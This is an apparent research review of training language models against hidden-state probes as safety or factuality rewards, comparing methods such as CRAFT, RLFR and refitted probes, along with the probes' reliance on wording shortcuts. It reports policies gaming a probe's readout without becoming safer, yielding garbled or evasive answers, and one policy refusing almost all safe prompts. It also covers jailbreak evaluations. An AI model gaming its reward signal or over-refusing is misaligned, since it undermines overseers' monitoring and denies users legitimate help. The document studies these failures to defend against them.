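Luo and colleagues trained two reasoning models on 2,500 harmful prompts from R2D-R1, and added harmless prompts because training on harmful ones alone had caused over-refusal. They tested the models on 100 JailbreakBench prompts and on StrongREJECT, with and without two attacks that disguise the request. GPT-4o judged the reasoning, and the StrongREJECT scorer judged the final answers.

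They compared CRAFT with six other methods. SafeChain, RealSafe and STAR fine-tune models on examples of safe reasoning, and SafeKey adds training signals to STAR. IPO replaces unsafe reasoning steps and trains on the resulting preferences. It is unrelated to the IPO loss that Deng and colleagues tested. ReasoningShield detects risks in reasoning. In the table, harm is the average score for reasoning and answers on both safety benchmarks, and accuracy is the average over three mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark.

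| Method | Harm, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Harm, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Accuracy, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 0.567 | 0.524 | 43.7% | 56.9% |
| ReasoningShield | 0.511 | 0.423 | 41.7% | 47.8% |
| SafeChain | 0.439 | 0.354 | 40.3% | 50.8% |
| SafeKey | 0.166 | 0.161 | 44.8% | 57.3% |
| RealSafe | 0.154 | 0.183 | 41.0% | 50.9% |
| STAR | 0.112 | 0.159 | 41.2% | 51.6% |
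| IPO | 0.084 | 0.130 | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| CRAFT | 0.062 | 0.099 | 48.1% | 60.2% |

CRAFT lowered harm scores by an average of 82.1% for reasoning and 89.6% for answers compared with the untreated models. It beat IPO, the next best method, by only 0.02 to 0.03.

The StrongREJECT scorer supplied the textual reward and also graded the final answers, which could favour CRAFT. Luo and colleagues therefore repeated the JailbreakBench evaluation with Llama Guard as the judge. CRAFT kept its lead over IPO, scoring 0.026 against IPO's 0.034 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 0.105 against 0.137 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Llama Guard isn't fully independent either, because it checked the labels that define CRAFT's regions. Still, most of the policy's improvement is unlikely to come from one judge's mistakes.

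The accuracy gains are harder to explain. R1-Distill-Llama-8B went from 91.8% to 98.9% on MATH-500, or from 41 wrong answers to about 6. Luo and colleagues credit the high-quality reasoning the model sees in training. However, the training prompts concern safety, and the same model gained only 2.9 points on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics test. Another team should reproduce the gain before developers rely on it. As with SRR, results on mathematics are weak evidence about over-refusal.

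### Removing one reward at a time

Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking without each part of CRAFT. The table averages the harm scores over the two safety benchmarks.

| Version | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| No textual reward | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| No latent reward | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| No consistency reward | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| No learned regions, so textual reward only | 0.56 | 0.29 |
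| Untreated model | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Removing the consistency reward hurt results more than removing any other single reward, and removing the textual reward hurt them least. But the version without the textual reward still used the text scorer, because the consistency reward depends on *P*.

The version with only the textual reward did suspiciously badly. It was trained on the same score that graded its final answers, yet that score fell only from 0.40 to 0.29, whereas *SAVeR²* found that ordinary GRPO could make final answers safe. Settings that suit three rewards may not suit one, so the table probably exaggerates how much the hidden states add to the safety of answers. The case for using hidden states is stronger for reasoning, which the textual reward does not measure.

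### Probe scores as rewards for factual accuracy

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer factual errors. Because its method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), targets factuality, the paper provides evidence about how a policy responds to a hidden-state reward, but not about whether such a reward makes a model refuse harmful requests.

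The system has four steps:

1. A probe finds the factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. For each claim that the second probe flags, the policy decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage doing so.
3. One reward probe scores retractions, and a separate one scores corrections.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring passages more likely.

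Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled the examples used to train all four probes. Using Gemini to provide the rewards for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, roughly 90 times as much as the probe rewards, which cost about $3,800.

During training, the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, not those of the policy. If *H* denotes the hidden states that a model computes for a prompt *x* and output *y*, the two possible designs are

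$$R_{\text{frozen}} = \mathrm{probe}\big(H_{\text{base}}(x,y)\big), \qquad R_{\text{own}} = \mathrm{probe}\big(H_{\theta}(x,y)\big)$$

When the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, a given text gets the same score throughout training, so the policy can raise its score only by changing the text. If the probe reads the policy's own states, as in CRAFT, the score can rise even when the text stays the same. A frozen model with a probe is in effect a reward model in which only the final readout has been trained, and as with any reward model, the policy may still find text that it overrates. The frozen copy also needs memory, about 24 gigabytes for 12 billion parameters at two bytes each.

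Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer false claims, but this figure covers the whole system, which also uses the probes after training to pick the best of 32 passages. The trained policy accounts for 10 points of the reduction. Another 35 come from inserting corrections and retractions into the answer as the model writes it, which makes later errors rarer, and 13 come from resolving individual errors. With the same monitoring and inserted passages but no reinforcement learning, the original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims, more than half of the full reduction.

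The side effects were small. The policy made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't become more accurate by saying less. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs. Across ten standard benchmarks, the largest drop was 2 points, on MMLU. Gemini also graded the factual tests, so an error it made in both labelling and grading could go unnoticed, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

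When the probes chose among 256 passages from the original model, they did nearly 15 points better than Gemma did when prompted to rate the same passages in words. Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's hidden states contain a ranking that it can't express. The comparison is uneven because the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma had only instructions.

### Can a policy satisfy the readout without becoming safer?

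The central objection to these methods is that a policy rewarded for a readout may learn to satisfy the readout while remaining just as harmful. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states as a general rule that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Critics call such optimisation "the most forbidden technique". Besides a failed training run, they worry about losing probes that developers may want for auditing the finished model. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes this concern as keeping interpretability as a test set, which loses its value if the model has trained on it.

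CRAFT's theory doesn't rule out the problem. Luo and colleagues prove that if GRPO reaches a policy that no small change can improve, *p_z* and *P* must be nearly equal. The proof assumes that the policy can shift its last hidden state slightly while its outputs stay the same. Such a shift can make the two scores nearly equal without changing the reasoning text, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the reasoning becomes safer. GPT-4o's ratings are better evidence that the reasoning became safer, because they depend only on the text.

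CRAFT also reads just one token. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that last-token and averaged probes were highly sensitive to answer length.

### Reading a frozen model

Nanda responds to the objection by arguing that training tends to find the easiest solution, so a probe only needs to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn. Prasad and colleagues' results fit this argument. After training, their reward probes selected good passages equally well from the policy's hidden states and from the original model's, so training hadn't noticeably changed the information the probes use. That comparison used a single training run, and they accept that longer optimisation might give a different result. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's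 Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath said that such techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tested frozen models on harmlessness. It found that having a frozen model read the policy's text prevents the policy from disguising its hidden states but doesn't remove the pressure to find text that scores well. Training still needs a KL penalty or a length limit to restrain that pressure. In one experiment, a probe reward quickly lowered Llama's harm score, but between updates 15 and 30 the policy refused almost every safe prompt.

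The choice of probe mattered too. When an attacker supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, harm scores were 0.04 for Mistral and 0.02 for Llama after training with a difference-of-means direction, the kind LEGEND uses. They were between 0.31 and 0.44 with the other probes in the comparison, including one refitted during training.

### Refitting the probe

A developer can also keep reading the policy's own hidden states and refit the probe as they change. The hybrid reward of Deng and colleagues is updated on every batch, but on labels it produced itself. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) refitted their probe on 1,500 labelled answers from BeaverTails, which they ran through the current policy again after each update. These labels give the probe outside information about harm throughout training.

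Training started from two models that readily complied with harmful requests, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose refusals had been removed. When the probe stayed fixed while the policy's states changed, the probe's loss fell to zero but the harm score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the failure that critics predict. Continuously refitting the probe substantially reduced harmful answers while preserving at least 95% of the models' general ability. With few labelled examples, this gave a better balance of safety and ability than DPO, though DPO caught up at 5,000 pairs.

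Libon and colleagues differentiate through the probe, which gives a stronger training signal than reinforcement learning does. The gradient specifies exactly how to change the hidden states to lower the loss, whereas GRPO supplies only a score for each output. The failure of their fixed probe therefore doesn't show that CRAFT would fail in the same way. Nanda is also less worried when no gradient passes through the probe, although one commenter on his post expected reinforcement learning to do wider damage, including to other probes.

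Nanda is more concerned about refitting, because it might gradually train a model whose states no probe can read. Libon and colleagues found no sign of this. They trained new linear probes on the finished models and measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. These runs were short, though, so they can't rule out a slower decline.

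The trained models still didn't learn to decline, and explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their responses to harmful prompts. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Many other responses, especially Mistral's, were garbled text. Such answers are harmless and score well on the probe, but they would give a user with a legitimate question neither useful information nor a clear refusal.

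### Adding a reward for the text

A reward for the text itself can rule out some of these answers. CRAFT adds a text reward for safety, and *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) combines a frozen probe for harmful intent with an ordinary reward model for qualities such as helpfulness or fluency. Prasad and colleagues multiply the probe's score by the original Gemma's ratings of whether the passage is legible and on topic. A garbled passage that scores 0.9 on the probe and 0.1 for legibility therefore earns at most 0.09. In a weighted sum like CRAFT's, a high score on one reward can make up for a low score on another.

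The evidence for this reply is mostly indirect. CRAFT's final answers were three times as harmful without the textual reward, but no experiment isolates how much the legibility ratings helped RLFR. A text reward also reintroduces the extra computation and the mistakes of a separate judge, as with guard models.

For harm that is visible in the text, a text judge may be enough. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They used either a probe or a text classifier to pick the best and worst replies, then trained the model on those pairs with DPO. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with the probe and to 11% with the classifier. The three-point difference comes from a single run, and the same classifier graded the results, which favours the model trained with it. New probes detected toxicity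 better after training with the probe (AUROC 0.93) than after training with the classifier (0.77), the opposite of what the objection predicts. But the probe had scored all the replies before training began, so the policy had no chance to influence its own score.

Wehner and Fritz hadn't expected the probe to perform best on toxicity. They see more promise in using probes to detect dishonesty, which is hard to judge from text alone. Libon and colleagues have since tested this with Qwen3-14B. Training against refitted probes raised its honesty score from 0.47 to as much as 0.75 on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs. Its answers stayed coherent and relevant, unlike those of the models trained against harmfulness probes.

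## Whether hidden states reveal harm or only its usual signs

Researchers usually train hidden-state rewards on examples where harmful and safe answers also differ in other ways. LEGEND contrasts compliant answers with stock refusals, SRR's labels came from keywords, and cautious phrasing is probably more common among the safer answers in PKU-SafeRLHF. A readout trained on such examples may detect harm or only these other differences, depending on what the hidden states contain and what the readout can ignore while still fitting the examples.

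### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Chat models seem to represent harm separately from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests by whether they are harmful and whether the model refused them. Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the two properties can be distinguished only by looking at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

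Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template tokens that end the user's turn. Models refuse much less often when those template tokens are missing. At the last token of the request, the hidden states of harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to those of other harmful requests, but at the last token of the prompt they were closer to those of harmless requests that the model had answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. Among the neighbouring positions they checked, only the last token of the request grouped requests by harm in every model.

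Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1. Adding either direction to the hidden states of a harmless request makes the model refuse, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. They therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

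This is good evidence that the harm direction affects how the model judges a request. It is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because "No" is both the correct answer and a typical word of refusal. A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected on the forum LessWrong that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may only trigger words associated with refusal. A reward based on this signal would give an answer a higher score for containing an apology.

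### What a reward trained on refusals picks up

These experiments used hidden states from the request, before the model had written anything, but a reward model has to score answers. Both answers in a preference pair follow the same request, so the request's harmfulness largely cancels when training compares them, leaving the harmful content of one answer and the refusal wording of the other.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for harmful content and one for refusal wording. If compliant answers have the state (3, 0) and refusals (0, 4), the difference is (−3, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives the direction (−0.6, 0.8). Projecting four kinds of answer onto this direction gives these scores:

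| Answer | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | (0, 4) | 3.2 |
| Apology followed by harmful instructions | (3, 4) | 1.4 |
| Harmless explanation without an apology | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Harmful instructions | (3, 0) | −1.8 |

The score orders every training pair correctly, but it also ranks harmful instructions that include an apology above a harmless explanation. Ranking accuracy on similar pairs would not reveal this error, because those pairs contain only refusals and plain harmful answers.

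*HARC* (2026) extends both directions to the answer's tokens, which are closer to what a reward model scores. It uses 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench, 300 harmless ones from a chat dataset, and the model's own responses to them. A safety-trained model will refuse most of the harmful prompts and answer most of the harmless ones, so harmful prompts and refusals probably coincide again in this data.

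Deleting the refusal direction from the hidden states wouldn't reliably solve the problem. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several directions that control refusal independently of one another. Zhao and colleagues also found that harm directions vary more between categories of harm than refusal directions do. A single direction fitted to many kinds of harm may therefore capture refusal better than harm.

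### Probes that failed on new datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case against probes. They trained linear SVMs, the same kind of classifier Deng and colleagues use, to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the last token's hidden state. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but between 0% and 43% on harmful prompts from other datasets.

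To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. GPT-4o then paraphrased these rewrites to change their structure too. The table shows the percentage of prompts each probe classified correctly. The last column shows how often the model itself recognised the original prompts as harmful when asked directly.

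| Model | AdvBench, probe trained on it | AdvBench, probe trained on BeaverTails questions | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased rewrites | Model asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0 | 34.2 | 24.4 | 82.7 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 41.7 | 20.6 | 96.0 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 43.4 | 26.4 | 99.8 | 99.4 |

The probes labelled about three quarters of the harmless rewrites as harmful, but classified most of them correctly after the phrasing changed. They also labelled 40–80% of XSTest's harmless prompts as harmful, so they relied on alarming words as well as sentence structure. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached 84–100% accuracy on the original datasets. In two-dimensional plots, the harmless rewrites lay among the harmful prompts, which is another reason not to rely on Deng and colleagues' plots of safe and unsafe answers.

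Wang and colleagues conclude that superficial learning is inherent to probing because other layers and types of classifier gave similar results, but their experiments don't establish this. The harmful and harmless training prompts came from different datasets, with at most 500 from each. The harmless prompts were mostly commands and the harmful ones mostly questions. AdvBench consists of commands, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would label its prompts harmless. That could explain why accuracy was far below 50%. No training example required the probe to separate two prompts with the same structure.

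When asked directly, the models identify harmful prompts with near-perfect accuracy, without needing training on a particular dataset. But word counts can separate the same prompts, so this accuracy does not prove that the models understand harm. Asking them about the harmless rewrites would have been a better test.

### A harm signal that depends on wording

Zhao and colleagues also used their harm signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. It correctly classified 75% of the prompts that used persuasion to get harmful answers from Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Karne (2026) reimplemented Latent Guard in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* and tested how much it depends on wording.

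Karne prepared 647 harmful requests, each in three versions that differ in how openly they ask for the same thing. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the bluntest versions and 340 of the mildest at least once in eight attempts. Of the 344 requests that the model refused in their bluntest form but answered in a milder one, 297 received at least one answer that two judge models rated harmful, so the milder wording had not simply made the requests harmless.

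The next table covers the mildest versions. Each detector's threshold was low enough to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

| Detector | What it reads | Flagged, of requests the model refused | Flagged, of requests the model answered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% | 0.85 |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% | 0.86 |
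| Linear probe | Hidden states | 67% | 21% | 0.91 |
| Attention probe | Hidden states | 71% | 22% | 0.92 |
| Latent Guard | Hidden states | 66% | 24% | 0.83 |

Every detector did worse on the requests that the model answered, and the three that read hidden states did much worse. The model's harm signal was an average of 3.8 standard deviations lower for the version of a request it answered than for the bluntest version, and its refusal signal was lower too. Harm and refusal can therefore have separate directions and still depend on the same wording.

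Guard models share this weakness. When Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's hidden states in the direction that corresponds to blunter wording, without changing the text, the share of answered requests it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Shifting them in a direction computed only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, and shifting them in a random direction had no effect. A reward for answers with the same bias would score harmful content higher when it is worded mildly than when it is stated bluntly.

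The AUROC column is more relevant than the flagged shares for choosing between answers, because a reward only has to rank them correctly. With values above 0.8, the probes still usually rank a harmful request above a harmless one. But Karne's harmless prompts are ordinary conversations, which are easier to tell apart from harmful requests than two answers to the same request would be from each other.

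Better training data repaired much of the problem in Qwen3Guard. Fine-tuning it on all three versions of the harmful requests raised the share of held-out answered requests it flagged from 24% to 98%, but it then also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in the same three styles to the training data lowered these figures to 89% and 1.1%. Karne concludes that any style found under only one label becomes a shortcut. The stock refusals in LEGEND's training pairs are such a style. Karne didn't retrain any probes, so it is unknown how well this repair works for hidden-state readouts.

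### Pairs that differ only in the harmful part

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on data designed to remove such shortcuts. The two examples in each pair differ only in the words that determine the label. One pair consists of questions about which printer makes passable banknotes at home, with "twenty pound" in the harmful version and "stage money" in the harmless one. In two of the six datasets, both examples also have the same surrounding text and end with the same refusal, so refusal wording can't reveal the label.

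They measured a probe's error as 1 − AUROC and found that, with enough labels, it falls as the model gets larger:

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

Here *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters, and *A* and α depend on the task, the model family and the type of probe. Error fell with size on all six tasks in all five model families. For example, the error in judging whether statements are true fell from 0.18 with the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 with the largest. This trend would be surprising if the probes only recognised words, since small models represent words too. Wang and colleagues' earlier probes did not improve consistently with model size on unfamiliar data.

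With *D* labelled examples, the error is approximately

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

For truth judgement with Qwen2.5, *B* is 3,400. The formula gives the 7-billion-parameter model an error of about 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.14 with 10,000, and its minimum error is about 0.10. SparseRM reached 94% ranking accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF with only 1,000 labelled pairs. The tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't show that SparseRM used a shortcut. However, Wu and Wei saw similarly fast learning on public safety datasets, and a classifier based on word counts can also label many of them.

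Their own data contain word cues. Even after corrections, the general-harm dataset had 7,377 more pairs with "never" only on the harmful side than pairs with it only on the harmless side. That difference is about 1.4% of the pairs, too few to explain the results by itself. More importantly, the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so good results on them don't show that the probes work on data from other sources.

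Most of the tasks also concern requests. The one closest to reward modeling is a policy task, in which most examples contain a request, a model's answer and a written rule. Both examples in a pair have the same answer, and the probe has to identify which rule the answer breaks. Hidden states evidently carry information about how an answer is harmful, but this task never compares a harmful answer with a harmless one.

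### Probes against full-size classifiers

Anthropic has tested probes under more realistic conditions. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The test set included ways of disguising requests that were absent from the training data, and 2,500 prompts that human attackers had written against other classifiers. They compared the probes with separate language models, fine-tuned as classifiers, that used 0.6% to 25% as much compute as the main model. Some of the compute figures in the table are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its model designs confidential.

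| Detector | Added compute | Detected harmful prompts about as well as |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe on every token, smoothed, highest score kept | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | The 25% classifier |

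On unfamiliar attacks, a probe can thus match a classifier that needs much more compute. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that probes learn only the surface patterns of their training set. The training data probably explain much of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results. Claude models generated both the harmful and the harmless prompts, so a prompt's source was a less useful cue, and there were at least 70 times as many examples. Averaging over all tokens worked poorly, as it had for Deng and colleagues.

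*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) extends the comparison to exchange classifiers, which assess an answer together with the conversation before it, as a reward model does. Linear probes were about as robust as fine-tuned classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probes did worse when they used fewer layers, which supports Deng and colleagues' choice to use every layer. For Gemma 3 27B, a probe on all layers takes about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 1/140,000 of what the model needs.

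The finished system combines probes with external classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports 40 times less computation than its baseline exchange classifier and a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack obtained detailed answers to all eight target questions. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system increases compute by about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the previous generation. The attackers faced the combined system, so their failure isn't evidence that a probe alone would withstand attack. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that nobody had attacked their probes directly.

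*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) tests a detector called SIREN on broader kinds of harm. Like Deng and colleagues' hybrid reward, SIREN combines signals from several layers with learned weights. It beat open guard models on several benchmarks with 250 times fewer trainable parameters and generalised better to benchmarks it hadn't seen. However, if benchmarks share trigger words, any detector could look more general than it is.

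These studies suggest that hidden states contain a usable signal for harm, but that a probe detects it only when the training data contain no easier cue. The pairs used to train hidden-state rewards contain several such cues.

### Control experiments for a reward

A developer can test a reward for refusal style by writing four answers to each harmful request. Two are safe and two harmful, and one of each kind begins with an apology. All four should have the same length and end with the same sentence, so that a last-token readout can't rely on the final words. If *R* is the reward, the effects of safety and of the apology are

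$$\text{safety} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[R_{\text{safe, apology}} - R_{\text{harmful, apology}} + R_{\text{safe, plain}} - R_{\text{harmful, plain}}\big]$$

$$\text{apology} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[R_{\text{safe, apology}} - R_{\text{safe, plain}} + R_{\text{harmful, apology}} - R_{\text{harmful, plain}}\big]$$

In the earlier example with two-number hidden states, the safety effect is 1.8 and the apology effect 3.2, so that reward responds almost twice as strongly to an apology as to harm. Similar comparisons can isolate other cues:

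| Cue | Answers to compare | Expected result if the reward measures harm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Short and long versions of a safe answer and of a harmful one | Both safe versions score higher, whichever answer is longer |
| Trigger words | A warning that names the danger, and harmful advice without alarming words | The warning scores higher |
| Bluntness | The same harmful content in plain and in mild language | The two scores are nearly equal |

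Researchers should run the same tests on the reward and on two simple scorers trained on the same pairs, one that uses word counts and one that uses only answer length. If the reward doesn't clearly beat them on matched answers, its accuracy on ordinary pairs is no evidence that it detects harm.

A developer can also test for reliance on refusal by removing it from the hidden states. A needless refusal and a normal answer to the same harmless request differ in refusal but not in harm, so the developer can use such pairs to estimate several refusal directions. The developer then deletes those directions, retrains the readout and measures its accuracy again. Deleting the same number of random directions would show how much of any drop comes from losing information in general. If accuracy falls much further without the refusal directions than without the random ones, the reward probably relied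 on refusal, although the refusal directions may also carry some information about harm.

The reward model should then choose among new answers from a policy and a dataset not used to train it. People should label the chosen answers, because guard models also respond to blunt wording and could make the same mistakes as the reward model.
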